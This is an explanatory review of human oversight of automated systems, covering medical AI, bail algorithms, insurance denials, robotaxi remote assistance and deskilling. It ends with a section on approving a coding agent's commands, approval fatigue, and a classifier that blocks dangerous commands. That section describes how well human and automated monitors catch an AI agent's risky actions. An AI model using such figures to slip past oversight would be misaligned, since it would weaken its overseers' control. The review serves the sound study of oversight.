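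The people responsible for the cleared images are over the loop, supervising the system rather than reading each image. Vara's monitoring system tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection rate and recall rate, and returns all the images to radiologists if the figures fall outside set limits. According to Radiology Business (*Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*), Elías-Cabot and colleagues also want automatic image-quality checks and continuous monitoring in place before any programme works this way.

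*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms in England. The AI found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but raised about nine more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Both percentages are low because the count includes cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later. When the researchers then ran the system at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the new images differed so much from the old ones that they had to reset its threshold. An accurate model can therefore fail at a new hospital, and people need to monitor its overall results to notice.

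Software screened for diabetic retinal damage without a human reader before it did so in mammography. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which no specialist checked the software's answers. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. A false alarm has fairly mild consequences in this setting, because the patient can see an eye specialist.

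### Doctors with language models

Trials of language models, which can help doctors throughout a diagnosis, have gone less well than trials of screening software, which answers one narrow question about an image.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians on written cases. Half could use GPT-4 and their normal references, and half had only the references. Graders scored the diagnoses, the reasons for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI from Population Statistics to Individual Care* reports that physicians with GPT-4 were also not clearly faster, at 519 seconds per case compared with 565. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to Sánchez.

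A trial this size can miss a moderate benefit. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), a randomised trial in China, reports needing 35 physicians in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point difference, assuming individual scores had a standard deviation of 24 points. With 25 in each group, the detectable difference rises to 19 points under the same assumptions. The physicians with GPT-4 may therefore have gained somewhat more than two points, but they clearly left most of the model's advantage unused.

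Physicians who have access to a model may also not use it. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) addresses both problems. Each of its 101 attending physicians worked under more than one condition, so differences in skill between physicians largely cancel out. The researchers also analysed the answers twice, first by whether a physician had been offered AI and then by whether the physician had sent it at least one message or reported using another AI.

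Written cases also leave out the physician's conversation with the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an assistant that made suggestions by voice while the physician was still questioning a simulated patient. The paper argues that the benefit depends on both the model and how its advice fits into the physician's reasoning, and it reports a sign of overreliance. Physicians who hear a diagnosis early may ask only the questions that fit it.

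The most informative trial took place in ordinary clinics in Kenya from April to July 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to a patient record system with or without a language model. The model read their notes as they typed and warned them when a diagnosis or treatment seemed to conflict with national guidelines. The clinicians decided what to do about the warnings. Epocrates reports that reviewers who didn't know which group a note came from rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans higher in the group with the model.

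Patients, however, did about equally well. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% with the model and 2.0% without it. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the tool safe and emphasises the better decisions. Both points are fair, but the trial had little power to detect a benefit to patients because only about 200 treatments failed. If the groups were of equal size, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.4 percentage points fewer failures with the model to 0.8 more, and accounting for similarities among patients of the same clinician would widen it. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician decides, so even much better decisions may change few outcomes within two weeks.

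### Deliberately wrong advice

These averages combine cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* separated the two by giving some physicians recommendations with deliberate errors and others error-free ones. The physicians were trained in AI and could ignore the advice, but according to Sánchez, the errors still misled them. Sánchez also describes experiments in which readers of medical images became much less accurate when the AI was wrong or had missed a cancer.

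The physicians' trial compared correct AI advice with wrong advice but had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether wrong advice made physicians less accurate than they would have been alone. Suppose physicians diagnose 60% of cases correctly by themselves, 75% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. The trial's two groups would differ by 15 points because correct advice helped, even though wrong advice did no harm compared with having no AI.

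With all three groups, a hospital could work out how reliable a model has to be. If correct advice raises accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 20, the model helps on average as long as it is wrong in fewer than a third of cases. A good current model would easily meet that standard on many kinds of cases. But its advice could still be wrong most of the time for some patients, such as those with an unusual disease, without this showing in the average.

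### Useful information, badly combined

Doctors may also fail to improve on a model even when they have information that the model lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) tested this with professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI hadn't used.

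Patients' histories made the radiologists more accurate, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. Yet the AI's predictions didn't reliably improve their diagnoses. Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the AI's evidence as independent of what they had already seen in the image, an error called correlation neglect.

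A made-up case shows how these mistakes interact. A radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI gives a warning that is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. If the warning is entirely new evidence, the odds become 9 to 4, or a 69% chance. A radiologist who gives the warning half its proper weight multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 9 and arrives at 43%, which might leave a sick patient untreated.

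But suppose half of the AI's evidence is a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account. Then the correct multiplier is 3 and the correct answer is 43%, but a radiologist who fully trusts the AI would arrive at 69%. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would help in the first case and do harm in the second. They would need to know how much of the AI's evidence they had already seen, and the AI's score doesn't show this.

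Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases are best given to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help. This may be too pessimistic for screening. In the MASAI trial, Swedish radiologists who saw the AI's scores and marks found more cancers than two colleagues working without them. They also seem to have improved during the trial, since detection was 20% higher than in the control group among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher over the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned from the results of the women they recalled. Most laboratory experiments leave out this outcome feedback.

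### Triage, second reader or adviser

Triage has the best support in the form tested by MASAI, where AI determines how many radiologists read an image and at least one always does. ScreenTrustCAD supports using AI in place of one of two readers, and it used the same examinations for every comparison. In mammography, the only evidence on leaving images unread by radiologists comes from the Córdoba study and the German calculation, and both support it.

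How much AI advice helps doctors depends on the task. During colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, software can point out growths called adenomas, which may later become cancer. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which this raised the share with at least one detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, and another of 1,058 patients in which it rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* includes a study of breast screening in Korea, where a single radiologist reads each image, in which detection was 13.8% higher with AI. In these tasks, the software marks a spot that the doctor can look at again. A language model's diagnosis is harder to check in a few seconds, which may be why its advice has helped less.

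None of these screening trials measured deaths. MASAI didn't measure overdiagnosis either, and the colonoscopy trials didn't count later bowel cancers. The trials were also too short to show whether doctors lose skill by relying on AI. The software has changed since MASAI's last participants had their mammograms in 2022, and GPT-4 is several generations old.

Researchers could test what the last human reader adds by taking images that the software classifies as normal and randomly assigning them to one radiologist or none. The trial would have to be very large, because at the rates in PRAIM, radiologists would find 6 to 12 cancers in 50,000 of these images.

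## Records of deployed systems: what happens when people override

In a screening trial, researchers can choose which images a radiologist reads. Courts, welfare offices and insurers seldom allow such trials, but they keep records of what a system recommended and what a person decided. These records cover years of decisions with real consequences.

### Bail and the missing outcomes

A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The risk of release is *misconduct*, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Court records show whether released defendants committed misconduct, but not whether detained defendants would have. Because of this selective labels problem, researchers can observe the results of lenient overrides but cannot tell whether harsh ones prevented misconduct.

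*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic US city. A points-based algorithm scored each defendant's risk from 1 to 6, using facts such as age at first arrest and prior convictions. It recommended detention for defendants with the top score for new arrests, and release for everyone else.

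| Algorithm's recommendation | Share of cases | How often judges overrode it | Do records show the result of the override? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 84% | 12%, by detaining | No |
| Detain | 16% | 54%, by releasing | Yes |

In about 10% of all cases, then, the judge detained someone whom the algorithm would have released, and no record can show whether that was a mistake. (Detention here includes setting bail that the defendant didn't pay.)

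Outcomes are available for the lenient overrides, in which judges released defendants against the algorithm's advice. These defendants were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than those released in line with the advice, but they had higher risk scores to begin with. The gap therefore mainly confirms that the scores predict misconduct, and is little evidence of whether the judges chose the right high-risk people to release.

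No one can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Assuming that all of them would have behaved well, or that all would have committed misconduct, narrows the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm only to between 0% and 98%.

### Comparing judges on the same shift

Defendants arrested at the same time and place get whichever judge is on duty, so the judges on a given shift see similar groups of people. But some judges released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%. Angelova and colleagues used the lenient judges to estimate how the people whom stricter judges detained would have behaved:

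1. Take all defendants with a risk score at or below some cutoff. For each judge, work out the share released and the misconduct rate among those released.
2. Fit a line through the judges' figures and extend it to an imaginary judge who releases everyone in the group. The misconduct rate at that point is the rate the algorithm would have if it released everyone up to the cutoff.
3. Repeat this for other cutoffs. Then compare each judge with the algorithm at the cutoff where both release the same share of all defendants.

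Suppose 80% of defendants are at or below a cutoff. Judge A releases 80% of this group and has a misconduct rate of 11%, Judge B releases 90% and has a rate of 12%, and Judge C releases 95% and has a rate of 12.5%. The line through these points reaches 13% when everyone in the group is released. Now suppose Judge D releases 80% of all defendants, the same share as the algorithm would with this cutoff, and 15% of those released commit misconduct. Judge D's discretion has added two percentage points to the misconduct rate.

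Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate separates skill from leniency. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but releases more people has the same misconduct rate as the algorithm would at that release rate. The method assumes that judges aim only to prevent misconduct, as the law in this city requires, and that the line stays straight all the way to 100%. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues used a different curve, counted only violent crimes, or weighted offences by their cost to society.

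The judges did worse than the algorithm by 2.4 percentage points on average. About 90% of them did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better, but the algorithm was a simple scoring system, and a more sophisticated one would have beaten about 95% of the judges. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this figure is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

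The comparison with random release implies, oddly, that judges detained safer people than they released, but this inference is fragile. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. For both figures to be right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. However, the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one point, so the rate for detained defendants could be anywhere from near zero to about 20%.

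Releasing everyone would still have increased total misconduct, even at a lower rate. About 1,950 more people a year would have been free, and at a 9% rate, that would have meant roughly 170 more cases of misconduct. More accurate predictions can't settle whether preventing those cases justifies jailing 1,950 people, because that is a question of values.

### What the better judges did differently

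The best judges overrode about as often as the others. Their experience, gender, race, party and legal training didn't predict their performance. Police work was the only background that did, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

Angelova and colleagues put a judge in the "better" group unless there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm, so the group may include some who did slightly worse. On average, though, its members had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it. These differences lasted into later cases, where a judge predicted from early cases to have a rate one point above the algorithm's was, on average, 0.69 points above it.

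The two groups made very similar use of the facts that the algorithm also had. To test whether something else explained the difference between them, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted judges' decisions from those facts alone. The better judges did better than they would have by following the model's predictions, and the worse judges did worse. When judges departed from those predictions, it was presumably because of information the algorithm didn't have.

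The judges' reports included descriptions of the charges, home addresses and court officers' notes about mental illness or threats to others. The worse judges were stricter with people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more lenient when an officer had noted an aggravating factor, which did predict misconduct. In a survey, they also gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money.

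The worse judges were also more easily swayed by unrelated cases. After they heard a case in which someone already on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

The better judges' results fit the pattern of a broken-leg case, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the algorithm lacks. But most of the judges had facts that the algorithm lacked and still lost accuracy when they overrode it. A court that wanted to allow overrides only from the better judges would also struggle to identify them, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise.

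### Overrides and the cost of being wrong

Judges may override a recommendation even when they don't think it is wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges probably had no better information in election season, but they had more to lose from releasing the wrong person.

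A recommendation can also make leniency safer for the judge. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright attributes this to recommendations changing the consequences of certain decisions for judges. For example, if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge may be able to point to the algorithm's advice.

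*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) cites a large randomised field trial in other courts, where giving judges risk scores had little impact on detention. The direction of disagreement also varies between courts. In the Wisconsin court that Ben-Michael and colleagues studied, the algorithm tended to be harsher than the judge when they disagreed, whereas in the mid-Atlantic city harsh and lenient overrides were about equally common.

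### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

An earlier record, from a child-welfare hotline, is more favourable to human oversight. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to *screen in* the report, which starts an investigation. Software shows the worker a risk score for the family. For a period, a fault caused the software to miscalculate some inputs, so some scores were wrong.

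De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used this fault as an unplanned test in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Suppose two families should both have a high score, but the fault gives one of them a low score. Workers who rely only on the displayed score will screen in the family with the wrong score less often, at the usual rate for low scores, while workers who rely only on the facts will screen in both equally often. The smaller the difference between the two rates, the more the workers corrected the error.

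Workers corrected at least some of the errors. They were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains that they could do this because the miscalculated inputs concerned the family's previous contact with child-welfare services, and workers could look up the correct history in the data systems.

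This is about the easiest kind of error for a person to catch, because the workers knew where to find the correct information. If the software had used the right history but given it too much weight, looking up the history wouldn't have revealed the problem. The workers also knew how to do the job without a score. The study therefore shows that experienced staff noticed one software fault in the tool's early years, but it isn't strong evidence about newer systems or about staff who have always worked with such a tool.

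It also does not show that the workers' final decisions were right. When a worker screens out a report, nobody investigates, and later harm to the child may go unrecorded. This is the selective labels problem again, here with outcomes missing for the families who were not investigated.

Later research suggests that overrides by child-welfare workers may also reduce racial disparities. Immigration detention staff, however, did much less to counter a change in their risk assessment tool. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that the tool stopped recommending release in June 2017. It then recommended detention much more often, but officers became only slightly more likely to override that recommendation. When officers did decide to release people, their supervisors overruled them more often than before.

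The immigration officers may have noticed the change and followed it as policy, which would differ from automation bias. The hotline workers, by contrast, had a clear reason to treat the wrong scores as mistakes. Override rates alone can't show whether an officer missed the change or noticed it and complied.

### Three hundred thousand denials in two months

Unlike the hotline workers, who had time to check a family's history, doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, allegedly spent almost no time on the claims they denied. Cigna's software, PxDx, compares the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two don't match under preset criteria, a doctor signs the denial.

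In 2023 ProPublica reported, from company documents and interviews with former officials, that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*, or 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months.

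The average may even overstate the attention each claim received. Patients suing Cigna allege in their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) that doctors denied claims in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening the patients' files. At 1.2 seconds per claim, a batch of 1,000 takes 20 minutes, and the average doesn't show whether the doctor looked at a few claims or none. *AI lawsuits spread to health* (Axios, 2023) reports that the patients also allege one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at the same speed.

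Cigna called ProPublica's report "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits misunderstood how PxDx works. It describes the process as a standard review similar to those of other insurers, Healthcare Dive reported. According to The Hospitalist, the company says the technology verifies the coding on claims.

If Cigna is right, the denials may mostly have been correct. Software can check whether a billing code matches an accepted diagnosis without a doctor's help, so in that case the doctor's signature added no accuracy. If some denials did depend on a patient's condition, 1.2 seconds wasn't enough time for a doctor to assess it. In both cases the software was effectively deciding alone, although a doctor was formally in the loop.

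The reported times can't show how many patients wrongly lost coverage. To estimate that, an independent doctor could review a random sample of the denied claims using the patients' files. Appealed claims are a poor substitute for a random sample, since patients who appeal may differ from those who pay the bill.

The litigation has not yet produced that estimate either. One patient withdrew a related lawsuit in November 2023. The remaining plaintiffs filed their third amended complaint in June 2024. Their central question is whether the process counts as the individual review that California's insurance law requires, and a court could answer it without establishing how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

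### Remote help for driverless cars

Driverless car companies also have a few people covering many decisions, but these people see only the cases that the software sends them. *Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) reports that Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars in February 2026. The agents don't watch the cars continuously. When the driving software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends an agent a question and can use or reject the answer. Most exchanges last only seconds, and the agent can then help another car.

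This is a form of deferral, except that the software makes the final decision. Some companies give people more control. Tesla told US Senator Edward Markey in a letter that its staff can steer a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars need help. Senator Markey asked seven of them, and all seven refused to say (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*). Waymo's figures can be used to calculate an upper limit on the help per ride. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and the company gave about 400,000 rides a week, so each ride could have used at most 106 seconds of an agent's time on average. Since exchanges last seconds, the rate could still be anywhere from several requests per ride to one in hundreds of rides. A count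 of requests would also exaggerate the need for people because, according to Waymo, the software resolves most of them before anyone responds (Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*).

Sometimes the person makes the system's decision worse. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport safety board, describes a case in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

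All seven companies had told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but in this case the software stopped correctly and then acted on the agent's wrong answer. Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or was looking at an outdated image. A missing licence seems unlikely, since the office's concern about Waymo's licences is with staff overseas and this agent was in Michigan. The drivers of five other vehicles also passed the bus.

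Remote staff have a clearer role once something goes wrong. After a Waymo car hit a pupil, who reported minor injuries, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

### Closed lanes

In the 2026 freeway incidents, the danger came from an unusual road layout. In May, Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide after its cars entered construction zones. It then recalled more than 3,800 cars to fix the problem, after at least 13 such cases (ABC7 News' *10 freeway closure*). Some of the cars had driven past ramp-closure signs (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo updated its software and resumed freeway rides in late July.

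*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that after the problem recurred, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Three cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another incident had involved highway patrol vehicles in San Francisco. The DMV called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the construction zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it also stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

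Later that month, Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, one because cars entered closed freeway lanes and the other because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Hale (2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*) counts 11 entries into closed lanes and reports that Waymo had already fixed the hand-signal fault but had no final remedy for the lane fault.

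Remote agents can help in such cases only if the software detects something unusual and requests help. If it mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it sends no request. In their statements, the DMV and Waymo don't say whether the cars asked for help, so the agents may have received requests and answered wrongly or too late. To find out, investigators would need each car's log of requests.

The people who did limit the risk were regulators and Waymo's managers, who oversaw the system rather than individual driving decisions. After looking at repeated incidents, they took the cars off a whole class of road, which didn't require them to recognise each closed lane in time. This oversight was slow and didn't work the first time, since the DMV says the November incidents occurred despite the earlier restrictions and corrections.

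New California rules, approved in April 2026, also let people outside the company start an intervention. Companies must answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds, and emergency officials can direct a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes (California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). A police officer at a road closure can therefore alert the company even if the car's software has detected no problem.

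None of this makes the cars more dangerous than human drivers overall. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. But the freeway incidents would hardly affect an injury statistic, because nobody was hurt.

### Information, time and feedback

| Reviewer | Information beyond the model's | Time | How the reviewer could learn of a mistake |
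|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judge | Details of the charge, officers' notes, signs of mental illness | Decision usually made before a hearing of under five minutes | From released defendants' misconduct, though another judge often hears the new case |
| Child-welfare call worker | Correct family history, the caller's account | Enough to look up records | From an investigation, if the worker screened the report in |
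| Insurance doctor | The patient's file, allegedly unopened | 1.2 seconds on average, as reported | From an appeal, if the patient makes one |
| Remote agent for driverless cars | Little, because the agent sees through the car's sensors | Seconds | From audits of logged requests |

People seem to need information that the software lacks to make useful overrides, at least when the model is already good, but the bail study shows that having it isn't sufficient. The hotline workers and the judges both had such information. The workers' information directly contradicted a wrong input, while the judges had to decide how much an address or a diagnosis mattered. People also need time to use what is available to them. A patient's file might have changed a Cigna doctor's decision, but it couldn't if the doctor never opened it.

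Remote agents may get the best feedback of the four groups. Tesla says that its trained leads audit random requests for help, and that agents with knowledge gaps stop work for extra coaching. Bail judges mostly see each other's failures and get no feedback on detentions. Poor feedback could explain why so many judges keep doing worse than the algorithm, but nobody has tested this by giving feedback to some judges and not others. The four settings also differ in staff, software and stakes, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one condition.

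### What records can show about causes

The most convincing studies of records rely on an accident or rule that changes one thing while leaving the cases similar. The bail studies used differences in which judge was on duty or whether a recommendation appeared, and the hotline study used a software fault. Cigna's review times and Waymo's incidents have no such comparison. They show how a process worked, or how it failed in a particular case, but not how many errors the people involved prevented.

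Public records of driverless cars also over-represent failures. The school bus had cameras that recorded the car going past, and investigators published the agent's wrong answer. When an agent's correct answer prevents a mistake, there is usually nothing to investigate. The known incidents therefore can't show whether agents prevent more mistakes than they cause.

Even the bail study can't show whether the algorithm's score improved judges' decisions, because the judges always saw it. The study can show that most of them did worse than the algorithm alone, but they may have been even less accurate without the score. The court also didn't record what judges would have decided before seeing the score, so nobody can work out the reliance patterns.

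Courts could make their records more useful by having judges enter a provisional decision before they see the score and give a reason whenever they override it. Researchers could then tell whether a judge agreed with the score independently or deferred to it, and check which reasons tend to accompany good overrides. To evaluate harsh overrides, they would still need cases to be assigned to judges almost at random.

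## Workplace studies: how oversight changes with long use

The bail judges saw risk scores for more than three years, but nobody tested whether they became better or worse at judging defendants without a score. Bainbridge's irony of automation is a reason to expect that they became worse, because the operator of a system that works well is out of practice when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies the same idea to current AI.

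### Vigilance, situation awareness and skill

If the software that flags bleeds in head scans stops working, the radiologist on duty may not notice for an hour. This is a failure of *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. A radiologist who does notice may not know which scans in the queue the software had already assessed. This is a loss of *situation awareness*, an understanding of what is currently happening, which tends to fade when people watch a process instead of taking part in it. Even a radiologist who knows which scans were assessed may have lost *skill*, and read scans less accurately without the software than they did five years ago.

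A tired reviewer can recover by taking a break, and one who has lost track of a task can catch up, but only practice restores a lost skill. Researchers can't tell which of these remedies a radiologist needs if they only count missed bleeds.

The next table shows why it is hard to stay vigilant when errors are rare. In the example, a reviewer approves or rejects 200 outputs a day, spending one minute on each. The shares of errors caught are invented.

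| | Wrong once in 20 | Wrong once in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs between errors, on average | 19 | 1,999 |
| Errors the reviewer meets | 10 a day | 1 every 10 days |
| Days without any error | Almost none | 90% |
| Errors in 20,000 outputs | 1,000 | 10 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 80% | 30% |
| Errors that get through | 200 | 7 |
| Reviewing time per error caught | 25 minutes | 111 hours |

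The reviewer of the better system is much less alert, yet far fewer errors get through, so Bainbridge's irony is not a reason to choose a worse system. The danger is that a good system may suddenly get worse. If a faulty update makes it wrong once in 20 outputs and the reviewer still catches only 30% of errors, 700 get through instead of the 200 that an alert reviewer would miss.

### Colonoscopy without the software

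Researchers can measure the loss of skill in colonoscopy because doctors who use software to find adenomas sometimes have to work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on or off. They compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction and the three months after, excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

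Before the software was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of patients (145 of 648) when working without it. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

However, other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The endoscopists were busier, and there is no record of how long they spent looking. The patients were also slightly younger, and adenomas are much more common after 60. The drop was about as large after adjusting for age group and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

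With the software on, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a higher rate than without it in the same months but lower than before they ever used it. This makes the result harder to interpret. Either their own searching had declined so much that the software couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation and point out that it would also affect the randomised trials of this software. If doctors in those trials search less carefully on days without AI, part of the software's apparent benefit comes from worse performance in the comparison group.

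The drop was also uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, so five people account for about two thirds of the drop. The centres with the highest initial rates fell the most, which can happen by chance after an unusually good period. The endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the losses were mostly among less dangerous growths.

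Even if the software did cause the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong name for it, because people probably don't lose in three months what they learned over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists became less motivated and less focused when working without AI, which sounds more like a loss of vigilance. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while the software was running.

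### Follow-up in Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the share of patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so the Norwegian rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

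| Endoscopists | Before AI | Later, without AI | Use of AI at the later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | On other days |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | None |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | None |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. But the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23%, so the study could have missed a real loss. The inexperienced group had on average 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. Three of its seven members also did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. The experienced group had gained nothing from the software while it was on, so they may never have relied on it.

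Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop was temporary, occurring while doctors still use AI on other days and disappearing once the software is gone. Evidence from Japan counts against this. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a hospital that had the software in half of its examination rooms for three years. Its doctors also worked both with and without AI, and their detection rate without it didn't decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), some of the 53 endoscopists were good at finding adenomas from the start, and these continued to improve without AI. But ordinary learning over three years could have masked a loss, so the Japanese evidence doesn't settle the question either.

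The harm from losing unaided skill would depend on how often doctors have to work without the software. If the software adds four detections per 100 patients when it is on, and reliance on it leads to six fewer per 100 when it is off, total detections still rise as long as it is off for fewer than 40% of examinations. A gain of four is realistic. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at US veterans' facilities that received the software and hardly changed at those that didn't. An editorial published with that study raises a separate concern, that trainees may rely on the software and never acquire the skill, which nobody would discover until the software was unavailable.

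### Approving what an agent does

An endoscopist examines a few patients a day, while someone supervising an AI agent may approve dozens of actions in an hour. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company changed the default for most of its subscription plans, so that a program called a classifier checks for dangerous commands instead.

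Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* cites users' approval of 97% of the requests they see as one reason for the change. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve the same share, and Anthropic acknowledges that most are probably routine, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

Test results relayed by Hyrax, a software vendor, are more informative. Human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify a change that it also credits with making customers more productive, so it had an interest in the result.

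Fatigue can explain why the share of dangerous commands that testers stopped fell from 17% to 5%, but not why they let 83% through when they had barely started. They may not have known enough about what a command would do, in which case a rested user would do little better than a tired one.

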